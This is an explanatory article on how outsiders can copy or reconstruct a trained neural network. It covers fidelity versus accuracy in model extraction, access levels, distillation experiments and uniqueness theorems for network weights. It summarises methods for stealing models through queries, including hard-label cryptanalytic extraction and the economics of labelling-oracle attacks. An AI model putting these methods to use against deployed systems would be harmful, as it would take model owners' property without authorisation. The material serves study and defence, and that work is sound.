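# How easily outsiders can learn a trained model's internal structure, and why this differs from how well the model performs

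## What an outside learner can recover from a trained model

A trained model is a computer program, such as a spam filter or a language model, that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules someone wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers come close to those in the examples. The people who ran the training hold those numbers. Customers, competitors, regulators and most researchers have only outside access to the finished model, and what they can learn about it depends on what they want to know and what the owner lets them see.

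Most such models are neural networks, which consist of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 computes 6 − 4 + 1 on the inputs 3 and 4, and outputs 3. On the inputs 0 and 4, the sum is −3, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output on a particular input is its activation, which changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

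Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the function the neurons apply. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the option with the highest score is the hard label. A language model repeats this calculation, with the possible next fragments of text as its options. "Structure" can refer to several things inside a network, but for now it means the architecture together with the weights.

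### Teachers and students

To study how one can learn from a model, researchers train a second model to imitate it. The first model, called the teacher, responds to inputs, and the second, called the student, adjusts its weights until it gives similar responses. The teacher's owner may not know about the student. Security researchers call the unauthorised version model extraction, and they call the teacher the victim or target. When a company uses the same procedure to pass a large model's skill to a smaller one, it is called distillation.

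Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, work with a bare form of the setting. Their teacher has a single inner layer of M neurons and computes

y* = a* · σ(W*x + b*) + c*

Here x is the input, W* and b* are the weights and biases of the inner neurons, σ is the ReLU or a similar function, a* holds the weights used to sum the activations into the output, and c* is a constant. The student has the same form, with N neurons and its own W, b, a and c, which start out random. Training lowers the loss, which is half the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs over a large set of inputs.

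Theorists like this setup because the labels come from a network of known size. A student with the same kind of neurons, and at least as many of them, can fit those labels perfectly, so if it doesn't, the learning process is responsible. With photographs or medical records, nobody can be sure in advance that the student is able to fit the labels perfectly.

The experimenter also knows the teacher's weights. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) measures how close a student has come to the teacher by the overlap between their weights, which is the average of the products of corresponding weights. If every weight is plus or minus one, identical sets of weights score 1 and unrelated sets score about 0. Someone extracting a commercial model doesn't have its weights and can compare only the models' answers.

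### Four things to aim for

A student can resemble its teacher in more than one way, and extraction research has a standard taxonomy for this, which comes from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Write T(x) for the teacher's answer to an input x, S(x) for the student's, and y for the true answer. Their three realistic goals are then:

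- Task accuracy, the probability that S(x) = y on inputs drawn from the task. The teacher does not appear in the formula at all.
- Agreement, which the paper calls fidelity: the probability that S(x) = T(x) on inputs from some chosen source. Here it is the truth that does not appear.
- Functional equivalence, which requires S(x) = T(x) for every x in the domain, including inputs that no user would ever send.

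When the teacher makes mistakes, a student can't be both fully accurate and in full agreement with it, because agreement means reproducing those mistakes. A thief who plans to use the model wants accuracy. An attacker looking for inputs that fool the teacher wants agreement, because they will test candidate inputs on the copy first and need it to fail on the same ones as the teacher.

A fourth, stricter target is to recover the model's structure. Jagielski and colleagues consider a student with exactly the teacher's architecture and weights, but they call this a strawman because some changes to a network's weights leave all its outputs the same, and a learner can't distinguish such networks from any number of answers. A more sensible target is to recover the architecture and weights except for differences that don't affect the outputs. A learner who does this also achieves functional equivalence,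 since the recovered network computes the same function. Recovering only part of the structure achieves much less. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists inferring the architecture as a separate goal, and a learner could know how many layers a model has without being able to predict any of its answers.

The example below uses ten yes-or-no questions to show that these targets differ. The teacher gets questions 9 and 10 wrong. Student A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong. Student B is a lookup table, a list of answers copied from the teacher's ten.

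| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Teacher | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Student A | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Student B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

All three models answer eight of the ten questions correctly, so an accuracy test cannot distinguish them. But student A agrees with the teacher on only six questions, 3 to 8, because the two make their errors on different questions. Each question has two possible answers, so two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If student A had made its errors on the same questions as the teacher, its accuracy would be the same, but the two would agree on all ten.

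Student B gives the same answers as the teacher on all ten questions, including the ones the teacher gets wrong, so it is functionally equivalent to the teacher on those questions. But Student B is just a list of answers, with no neurons or weights, so examining it would not show how the teacher reaches its answers.

Student B also cannot answer an eleventh question, so a claim of equivalence needs a stated domain. Real domains are far too large to check in full. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and no one can try every combination. In practice, researchers estimate agreement on a sample, and the estimate depends heavily on which sample they choose. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers repeatedly trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures, with different random starting points and orderings of the data. Agreement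 was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures and 60.2% on pictures made of random pixels. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit the explanations some models give, recommends testing any claim to have recovered a model's function on evenly spread inputs as well as natural ones, because natural inputs may never reach some parts of the function.

Models that write text raise a further difficulty because two replies can give the same answer in different words. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, measure agreement with BERTScore, which scores how closely two texts match and is rescaled so that unrelated texts should score near zero. They used six extraction methods to train student models on a larger language model's replies to 1,000 queries. One method strips the replies down to the bare answers before training. Its student averaged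 61.05% on six tasks and scored 0.073 for agreement, while the most accurate student averaged 61.12% and scored 0.338. The agreement score alone does not distinguish a different answer from a different wording, and whether the low score is a failure depends on whether the learner wanted the teacher's phrasing.

### What the learner gets to see

An outside learner may have access to anything from a single word of the model's output to the whole model. Suppose the teacher labels a photograph using logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox.

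| What the learner receives | For this photograph | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | cat | black-box |
| Label and its score | cat, 67% | black-box or grey-box |
| All probabilities | cat 67%, dog 24%, fox 9% | black-box or grey-box |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | black-box or grey-box |
| Activations | the output of each inner neuron | grey-box or white-box |
| Open weights | the complete model, to run, inspect and alter | white-box |

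Researchers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Jagielski and colleagues treat even logits as one possible reply to an ordinary query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class the logarithms of the probabilities as grey-box access, along with activations. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what the learner received than to rely on the label.

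Each row of the table gives the learner information that the row above does not. Multiplying the three logits by ten leaves the label as cat but raises the probability of cat from 67% to more than 99.99%. Adding 100 to each logit changes neither the label nor the probabilities. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) makes the point about labels in general terms, and therefore measures agreement on labels separately from accuracy in recovering the weights. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that richer replies also reduce the number of queries needed for extraction, because each query returns more information. A learner with only labels may still succeed, but with more queries.

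When a model's weights are open, an outside learner doesn't need to reconstruct them through extraction but still has to work out what they do. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) keeps mostly to black-box methods, partly because the internals of large models are so complicated that they are hard to use even for someone who has access to them.

Outsiders who test the most advanced models have rarely had that problem, since their access has mostly been limited to queries and replies. A newer arrangement goes further than open weights in some respects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a first round of such assessments with four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI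 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, as each evaluation requires, and can also talk with the engineers, which weights alone don't allow.

### Easy to learn, for whom?

How easily a model can be copied depends partly on the learner, as experiments that change only the learner show. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) allowed 10,000 queries to a teacher that classified 78.4% of a set of photographs correctly. A student that had first trained on a large public image collection reached 78.1% accuracy. The same student with random starting weights reached 20.1%. These figures don't measure agreement with the teacher directly, but the gap in accuracy means that the second student must have given a different answer from the teacher on at least 58% of the photographs.

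In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often student models agreed with a commercial Amazon service that classifies the sentiment of texts. One student agreed on 36.4% of film reviews when it started from random weights, and on 84.5% when it had already trained on other text. Earlier training made much less difference in their tests on pictures of faces.

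The ranking of teachers from easy to hard can change with the student. Zhang and colleagues trained students on two teachers that classify pictures of clothing, one a plain two-layer network and the other LeNet, an early design for images. The queries were pictures of pure noise. A plain student reached 40.9% accuracy when it learned from the plain teacher and 23.6% when it learned from LeNet. A LeNet student reached 28.1% with the plain teacher and 62.6% with LeNet.

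How much a learner can recover also depends on its query budget. In another of their tests, a student with random starting weights reached 18.1% accuracy after 100,000 queries and 77.8% after a million, with the same teacher. A single agreement figure therefore means little without the number of queries used, and *SoK* recommends that researchers report the whole curve of agreement against queries. The learner is also limited by computing power, time and the supply of inputs it can send.

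Sandbrink and colleagues define learnability as the probability that a student reaches zero loss, given a particular teacher, the ratio N/M of student neurons to teacher neurons, and the training algorithm, averaged over random starting weights and random data. They estimate it by training many students on one teacher and counting the share whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸. In their setting, zero loss means that at least one student neuron matches each teacher neuron, so this probability measures recovery of the teacher's structure and may be called structural learnability. Output learnability is how closely a specified learner's answers agree with the teacher's after it learns from a specified amount of the teacher's output.

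How closely a student agrees with its teacher, and how likely it is to recover the teacher's structure, depend on the learner and its access, data and budget as well as on the teacher. Theorists sometimes make claims about every algorithm of a certain kind instead of a single learner. These claims are more general, but they still depend on the kind of algorithm. When the learner, access, data and budget are fixed, we can compare teachers and ask how their accuracy at their own task is related to the student's agreement and its chance of recovering their structure. The answer affects whether a model that is easier for outsiders to learn is also easier for them to judge safe.

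## Copying a model's answers compared with the model's own accuracy

*Learnability of Learned Neural Networks*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, measures two things for a range of image classifiers: how often each one is right, and how often a student trained on its answers agrees with it. The paper calls the second figure learnability, and it is a form of output learnability. For a teacher T, a student S and n new inputs x₁ to xₙ,

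L(T) = 100% × (number of inputs where S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)) / n

A teacher could in principle score 100% while being wrong about everything.

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten equally common classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The teacher first trains on 25,000 photographs with their true labels. It then labels another 25,000, and the student trains only on those labels. Finally, both networks classify the remaining 10,000, and learnability is the share of these photographs on which their answers match. The student and teacher train on different photographs because networks often fit their own training photographs almost perfectly. If the student learned from the teacher's training photographs, it would see few of the teacher's mistakes.

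| Teacher | Task accuracy | Output learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, 1,024 filters | 64.88% | 80.41% |
| ResNet18 | about 70% | about 70% |
| Fully connected, one layer | 40.88% | 50.18% |
| Fully connected, five layers | 42.76% | 46.12% |

ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, is about five percentage points more accurate than the shallow network. But the student trained to copy ResNet18's answers agrees with it about ten points less often than the shallow network's student agrees with the shallow network.

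In the last two rows, every neuron in a layer receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Going from one layer to five raises accuracy by about two points and lowers learnability by about four. However, the student's depth changes along with the teacher's, so learnability could drop because deeper teachers are harder to copy or because deeper students are worse at copying. Only a comparison with the student's depth held fixed can separate these explanations.

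The paper also reports results for teachers trained on photographs with random labels. These networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, but students barely learn to predict their answers to new photographs. This is probably because such a network has memorised thousands of unrelated labels, and its answer to a new photograph depends on accidents of how it stored them. (Untrained deep networks with random weights are also hard to copy.) A perfect score on the training data is therefore a poor guide to how easy a network is to copy. Accuracy on new photographs is a better guide, since a network trained on random labels can only guess at their true classes.

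Across all its experiments, the paper finds a mostly positive correlation between how well a teacher does on new photographs and how easy it is to learn. Some of this is arithmetic, since a teacher and a student that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, however the student was trained. The guaranteed minimum falls to 20% when each is right 60% of the time.

### How much agreement is copying

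Two networks can agree simply because they learned the same task. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate halves of a data set, with true labels, and found that they agreed about as often as each was right. This held approximately for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. Two ResNet18 networks with 70% accuracy should therefore agree on about 70% of photographs without either learning from the other. The learnability of ResNet18 in the table is no higher than this, so it is weak evidence that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

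Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found the same near-equality between agreement and accuracy when both networks trained on the same data, and attributed it to calibration. Suppose researchers train many networks, and on each of 100 photographs 70% of the networks answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The networks are calibrated as a group if 70 of those photographs really show cats and 30 show dogs. In that case a single network is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, also 0.58. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can get worse as networks disagree more, which is when estimating accuracy from agreement would be most useful. They also pointed out that checking calibration on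 new data requires the true labels.

The rule sometimes fails. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared teachers with control networks that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order. On a set of street-number photographs, the controls were right 95.2% of the time and agreed with the teacher 95.5% of the time, as the rule predicts. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, they were right 60.5% of the time but agreed with the teacher 84.7% of the time. The shallow network's 15-point gap between learnability and accuracy is therefore ambiguous too, because its student may have learned its peculiarities or shallow networks may resemble each other anyway. To find out, one would need to compare the teacher with a similar network that was not trained on its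 answers.

Shared errors are more informative than total agreement. The shallow network, as teacher, classifies 64.88% of photographs correctly, so shared correct answers can account for at most 64.88 points of its student's 80.41% agreement with it. At least 15.53 points must therefore be shared errors. The teacher is wrong on 35.12% of photographs, so the student repeats at least 44% of its errors. This fits the 2018 paper's finding that students copy about half of their teachers' errors.

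One reason is that the student cannot tell which labels are wrong. At this teacher's accuracy, about 8,800 of the 25,000 labels in the second step are mistakes, and the student fits them along with the rest. Networks can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. *Distributional Generalization* relabelled CIFAR-10 so that 50% of the images in each class kept their correct label, 30% got one wrong label and 20% got another. The trained network made the same substitutions on new photographs at close to the same rates. A real teacher's errors are more regular, because it always gives the same photograph the same wrong answer. Some photographs also mislead almost any network, whether or not it learned from a teacher. The errors that students fail to copy are probably those where the teacher scored two answers almost equally, so that a small difference between the networks changes the answer.

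*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small networks, with and without a teacher, to recognise the sprays of particles that top quarks leave in a detector. This comparison helps distinguish errors copied from a teacher from errors that networks share anyway. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the student trained with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's false alarms than the same student trained alone. When two teachers disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to raise a false alarm if its own teacher had. Distillation still removed many more false alarms than it added, so students became more accurate while copying some of their teachers' errors.

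The measure also overstates a student's success when the teacher gives some answers much more often than others. A teacher that answered "cat" to every photograph would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10, and a student would reach 100% agreement by always answering "cat" too. If a teacher gives one answer to 60% of inputs, a student that always gives that answer scores 60%. A standard correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest possible gain over chance. With ten evenly used answers, chance agreement is 10%, and a score of 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.78. With chance agreement of 60%, the same score becomes 0.50.

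CIFAR-10's balanced classes limit the problem for some teachers. In *Distributional Generalization*, networks that fitted their training labels perfectly gave each answer about as often as it occurred in training, even when up to 41% of their answers were wrong. A network too small to fit its training data may not do this.

Theory shows how far apart the two measures can get. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse three networks: a true rule t₀, a teacher t and a student s. The true rule depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a number δ sets how strong that factor is. They compare

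E(t, s) = ½ · average of (t − s)²

E(t₀, s) = ½ · average of (t₀ − s)²

The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so δ never enters its training. Hara and Hino prove that the student's distance from its teacher is the same for every δ, while its distance from the truth rises steadily with δ, and faster when the true rule has more neurons. Their networks have a single inner layer and idealised random inputs, but in general a student can't learn from its teacher what the teacher leaves out, and its agreement with the teacher doesn't show that anything is missing.

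### Students with room to match their teachers

Companies distil models to make them smaller, and a smaller student may lack the capacity to reproduce all of its teacher's answers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues ruled out this cause of disagreement by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so the two would agree perfectly if the student had the teacher's weights. They trained the students on the teacher's full probabilities and, in the main experiments, used no true labels.

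Distillation worked as intended with a small network and handwritten digits. The teacher learned from only 200 images and was correct about 85% of the time. When trained on enough additional images labelled by the teacher, the student agreed with it on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

The result was different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, which sorts photographs into 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training set. As the student's agreement with its teacher on test photographs rose, its accuracy fell, and agreement stayed below 80%. With little data, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it answered some photographs differently. When the teacher averaged the answers of three networks, which made it more accurate than any one student,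 agreement and accuracy rose together. Even then, the students with the highest agreement were not always the most accurate.

Stanton and colleagues also controlled for agreement that doesn't come from copying. They trained a second student by the same procedure on an independent teacher. This second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the student trained to imitate that teacher. Much of the agreement in these experiments therefore came from competence at the task.

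The researchers then looked for the cause. Using larger students barely improved agreement with a group of teachers, and the problem also appeared with another architecture, with a much larger set of photographs and with film reviews. To test whether the students were being trained on the wrong inputs, the researchers tried many ways of altering the training photographs. The best reached 86% agreement with a group of five networks, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping under the same settings. Adding photographs that the teacher had not trained on raised agreement slightly, to about 85% at best.

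Students often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs they trained on. In a test with ResNet-20, a smaller network, the student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 78.95% of the training inputs after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000. A different training algorithm produced lower agreement.

Stanton and colleagues also started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. With up to 25% teacher, training ended in a poor solution. With 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. A matching student therefore exists and is easy to reach from nearby, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't find it. They conclude that optimisation, the search for good weights, is a root cause of the low agreement. More varied inputs give more information about the teacher's function but also make this search harder.

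The conclusion holds for the networks and training methods tested. A better algorithm could raise the student's agreement with the teacher without any change in the teacher. A score taken at the end of training also doesn't show how quickly the student reached it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for speed by adding up the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities at every training step.

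Better accuracy after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. One was the separately trained network described above. The other was a student trained with a dummy teacher, which gave every class the same probability and so carried no information. In several of the image and sound experiments, students of the dummy teacher were the most accurate. A dummy teacher can improve a student by discouraging overconfident answers.

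The clearest contrast is on TinyImageNet. One set of teachers classified 99.98% of their training photographs correctly, so their answers there were almost the same as the true labels. Their students disagreed with them on 15.1% of test photographs, compared with 15.3% for the separately trained controls. A second set of teachers, trained on distorted photographs, classified only 84% of the training set correctly but was more accurate on the test photographs. Students of this set disagreed with their teachers on 13.6% of test photographs, compared with 19.6% for the controls. These students copied their teachers more closely because the teachers' answers differed from the true labels, which were available to anyone.

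When students did come to agree more with a teacher, the increase was largest on the teacher's wrong predictions. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 points on wrong predictions and by just over 2 on correct ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern. Some of the imbalance is expected, though, because competent networks already agree with most of the teacher's correct predictions, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

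### Language models that reason

Stanton and colleagues experimented mostly on image classifiers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) asked the same question about language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. They counted how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and measured how closely their written reasoning matched using BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words.

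Among students in the Qwen family of models, distillation helped the smallest most, raising its average mathematics score by 10.4%, compared with 0.2% for the student with 7 billion weights. But the students that performed best were not those that agreed most with their teachers. On six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between student performance and agreement ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings match, and −1 that they are reversed.) Only the two most negative correlations, −0.63 and −0.37, were statistically significant. On eight sets of commonsense questions, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. The correlations between performance and how closely students' reasoning matched their teachers' ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 in mathematics, and none was significant.

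"Performance" in the paper appears to mean the improvement from distillation, because in the same analysis it falls sharply as the student gets larger. The figures pool students of different sizes, and size affects both the improvement and the agreement, so the correlations don't show that copying the teacher less makes a given student better.

The students still needed sensible outputs from the teacher. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. But a student's gain was a poor indicator of how closely it matched the teacher's answers or reasoning. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary performance scores do not measure.

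### What a thief gets from the answers

An attacker who only wants to match a model's accuracy may not need the model at all. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) trained copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier and of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker had some of the victim model's training inputs, but not their labels. The paper compared copies trained on the victim's full probabilities, its hard labels, and the true labels. The copies learned at about the same speed and were almost equally accurate, so the victim had served as a labelling service, or "labelling oracle".

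In this setting, the inputs mattered more than the answers. An attacker with 10% of the training photographs made a copy that reached 79.21% accuracy, and one with half of them reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the victim model. An attacker with only 1% of the photographs could improve the copy a great deal by also sending unrelated or synthetic images, but with half of the photographs, such images added at most 1.4%.

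Unrelated images help only if the victim's answers to them carry information about its real task. Shafran and colleagues tested this by altering the victim to give plausible but false answers whenever its confidence was low. The extra queries then lost most of their benefit, except where they resembled real ones, as with ordinary sentences sent to the language model.

Hiring people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would cost about $2,000 to $2,400. One attack that invents its own images needs 20 million queries, so it saves the thief money only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000, or $0.00012. A thief with 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to $0.80 per photograph, but could also hire people to label them. The calculation changes when labels need an expert, as with medical images.

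The three sources of labels gave nearly equal results partly because of how the test was designed. The thief's inputs came from the victim's training set, where the victim was presumably almost always right, so its labels could hardly differ from the true ones. Full probabilities helped somewhat more than bare labels when the thief had little suitable data and its queries looked unlike the victim's data. The paper also leaves out attacks that aim to match the victim's answers, including its particular mistakes, which a thief can't get from human labellers.

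All of these experiments compare answers, and a student can come closer to its teacher's answers without coming closer to its weights. Stanton and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations. They started some students from the teacher's weights before training and others from unrelated random weights. On a scale where 1 means that two networks' activations have the same overall pattern, the first group scored 0.951 in the early layers and the second 0.939, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The two groups agreed with the teacher on 77.1% and 77.2% of test examples. Because the scale compares only overall patterns, two networks can score high on it with different weights and different circuits, the parts that carry out particular steps of a computation. The shallow network's 80.41% is the share of matching labels on 10,000 photographs, so it doesn't show whether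 any single neuron in the student corresponds to one in the teacher.

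## When a model's answers determine its weights

A student can match most of its teacher's answers without matching the teacher's weights, possibly because the answers don't determine the weights. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have worked out whether the answers determine the weights, usually assuming that the outsider sees the exact output for every possible input.

A network whose weights and biases are collectively called θ computes a function f_θ. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls θ identifiable if, whenever another setting η of the same architecture computes the same function (f_η = f_θ), η differs from θ only by trivial symmetries. For ReLU networks, the trivial symmetries are reordering the neurons within a layer and rescaling neurons.

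Identifiability means that there is only one structure to find, while learnability depends on whether a particular learner can find it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's weights to the secret key of a cipher. One small network in the paper has 210 parameters and 20 neurons. After allowing for rescaling, 190 numbers of 64 bits each remain, which makes 2^12,160 possible keys. Even if only one key fits, a learner that tries them one at a time will in practice never find it. Conversely, if many settings of the weights compute the teacher's function, a student may easily find one of them, but nobody could tell from the outputs whether it is the teacher's.

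### Changes that leave every output the same

The order of the neurons in a layer does not affect the sum that the next layer receives. For example, 3·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 1) is the same function as 5·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x). A layer of ten neurons can therefore be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function.

ReLU neurons also allow rescaling. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change:

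2·ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(2x − 2)

Any positive factor works in place of 2, so even a single ReLU neuron has infinitely many equivalent versions. But rescaling leaves only one number per neuron undetermined. Another network that Chen and colleagues mention has 32 neurons and 25,120 parameters, so rescaling leaves 32 numbers undetermined, and the network's outputs could still determine the other 25,088.

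The tanh function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, doesn't scale in this way. It does satisfy tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of a neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it changes nothing:

3·tanh(2x + 1) = −3·tanh(−2x − 1)

A ReLU neuron can't simply change sign, because ReLU(z) is active when z is positive and ReLU(−z) when z is negative. The two are related by

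ReLU(z) − z = ReLU(−z)

A student can therefore hold a neuron that points the opposite way from the teacher's, as long as something else in the student supplies the missing z. Several neurons can do this for one another, as in an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

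Every neuron in g is the reverse of one in f. The missing terms add up to (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4. This sum doesn't depend on the input, so the different constants in f and g can offset it. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, for instance, both functions equal −5.

Ramakrishnan proves that, apart from immediate symmetries such as reordering and rescaling, this identity is the only source of symmetry in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It requires the x₁ and x₂ terms to cancel exactly, which is rare. Every such network is arbitrarily close to one whose outputs determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

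### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer give the same output on every input, they can differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. A network is minimal if no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. It isn't minimal if one of its neurons has an outgoing weight of zero or ignores the input, or if two of its neurons are the same up to sign.

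The mathematician Charles Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, imagine an unknown network inside a black box, and an observer who may see its output for any input. They show that the outputs determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights, up to order and sign, under three conditions:

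- No weight or bias is zero.
- The biases within a layer all have different absolute values.
- The weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer are not in the ratio of two whole numbers, unless the denominator exceeds a bound that depends on the size of the layer.

Weights drawn at random meet these conditions. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) gives the full proof. Its main idea is to extend the network's function from the real number line to the complex plane.

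Take a network with one input t and one output. On the number line tanh is smooth, but in the plane it has singularities, which are points where it grows without limit. The proof uses the version tanh(z/2), whose singularities are at the odd multiples of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ therefore has its singularities at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ) / w, for every whole number m.

These points form an evenly spaced column. With w = 2 and θ = 1, the column crosses the number line at −1/2 and its points are π apart. The spacing determines the size of the weight, and the column's position then determines the bias, except that the weight and bias could both have the opposite sign.

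Second-layer neurons take the first layer's outputs as inputs. Near a first-layer singularity, those inputs grow without limit and pass through infinitely many of the values at which tanh is singular. The second layer's singularities therefore cluster around each first-layer singularity, and the third layer's cluster around those of the second.

To count the layers, Fefferman keeps only the points that have other singularities arbitrarily close to them, and repeats this until none are left. The number of rounds is the number of layers. The last points to disappear are the first layer's columns, which give its weights, and Fefferman then recovers the later layers one at a time. The condition on ratios keeps the columns distinguishable. If one column were at the odd numbers and another at the even numbers, together they would look like a single column at all the whole numbers.

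The theorem establishes that the weights are identifiable from the model's answers, but nobody could use this procedure to find the weights of a real model. Extending a function from the number line to the complex plane requires knowing it exactly, because two functions can be almost equal on the line and have completely different singularities.

In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) describe a later result that, apart from reordering neurons, all redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture comes from the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

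### ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, and at each crease some neuron switches on or off. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) use this geometry to study architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each one, they construct a network whose outputs determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. This proves that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that a network someone has trained is one of them.

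Grillo and Montúfar extend the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each inner layer. The identifiable weight settings they find fill a whole region, so a small change to the weights doesn't destroy uniqueness. But they find other regions where the weights are not identifiable, even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function. So removing every unnecessary neuron from a deep ReLU network doesn't guarantee uniqueness, unlike in Sussmann's theorem.

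Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain how this can happen with two inner layers. The second inner layer receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative. One of its neurons with positive weights and a positive bias therefore never switches off, and it can absorb the z that a reversed neighbour leaves behind. For any u and v that are zero or more,

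ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(u + 2v + 1) = ReLU(v − u) + ReLU(2u + v + 1)

With u = 3 and v = 1, both sides equal 8. Unlike Ramakrishnan's example, this one still works after small changes to the weights, because adjusting the always-active neuron can compensate for them.

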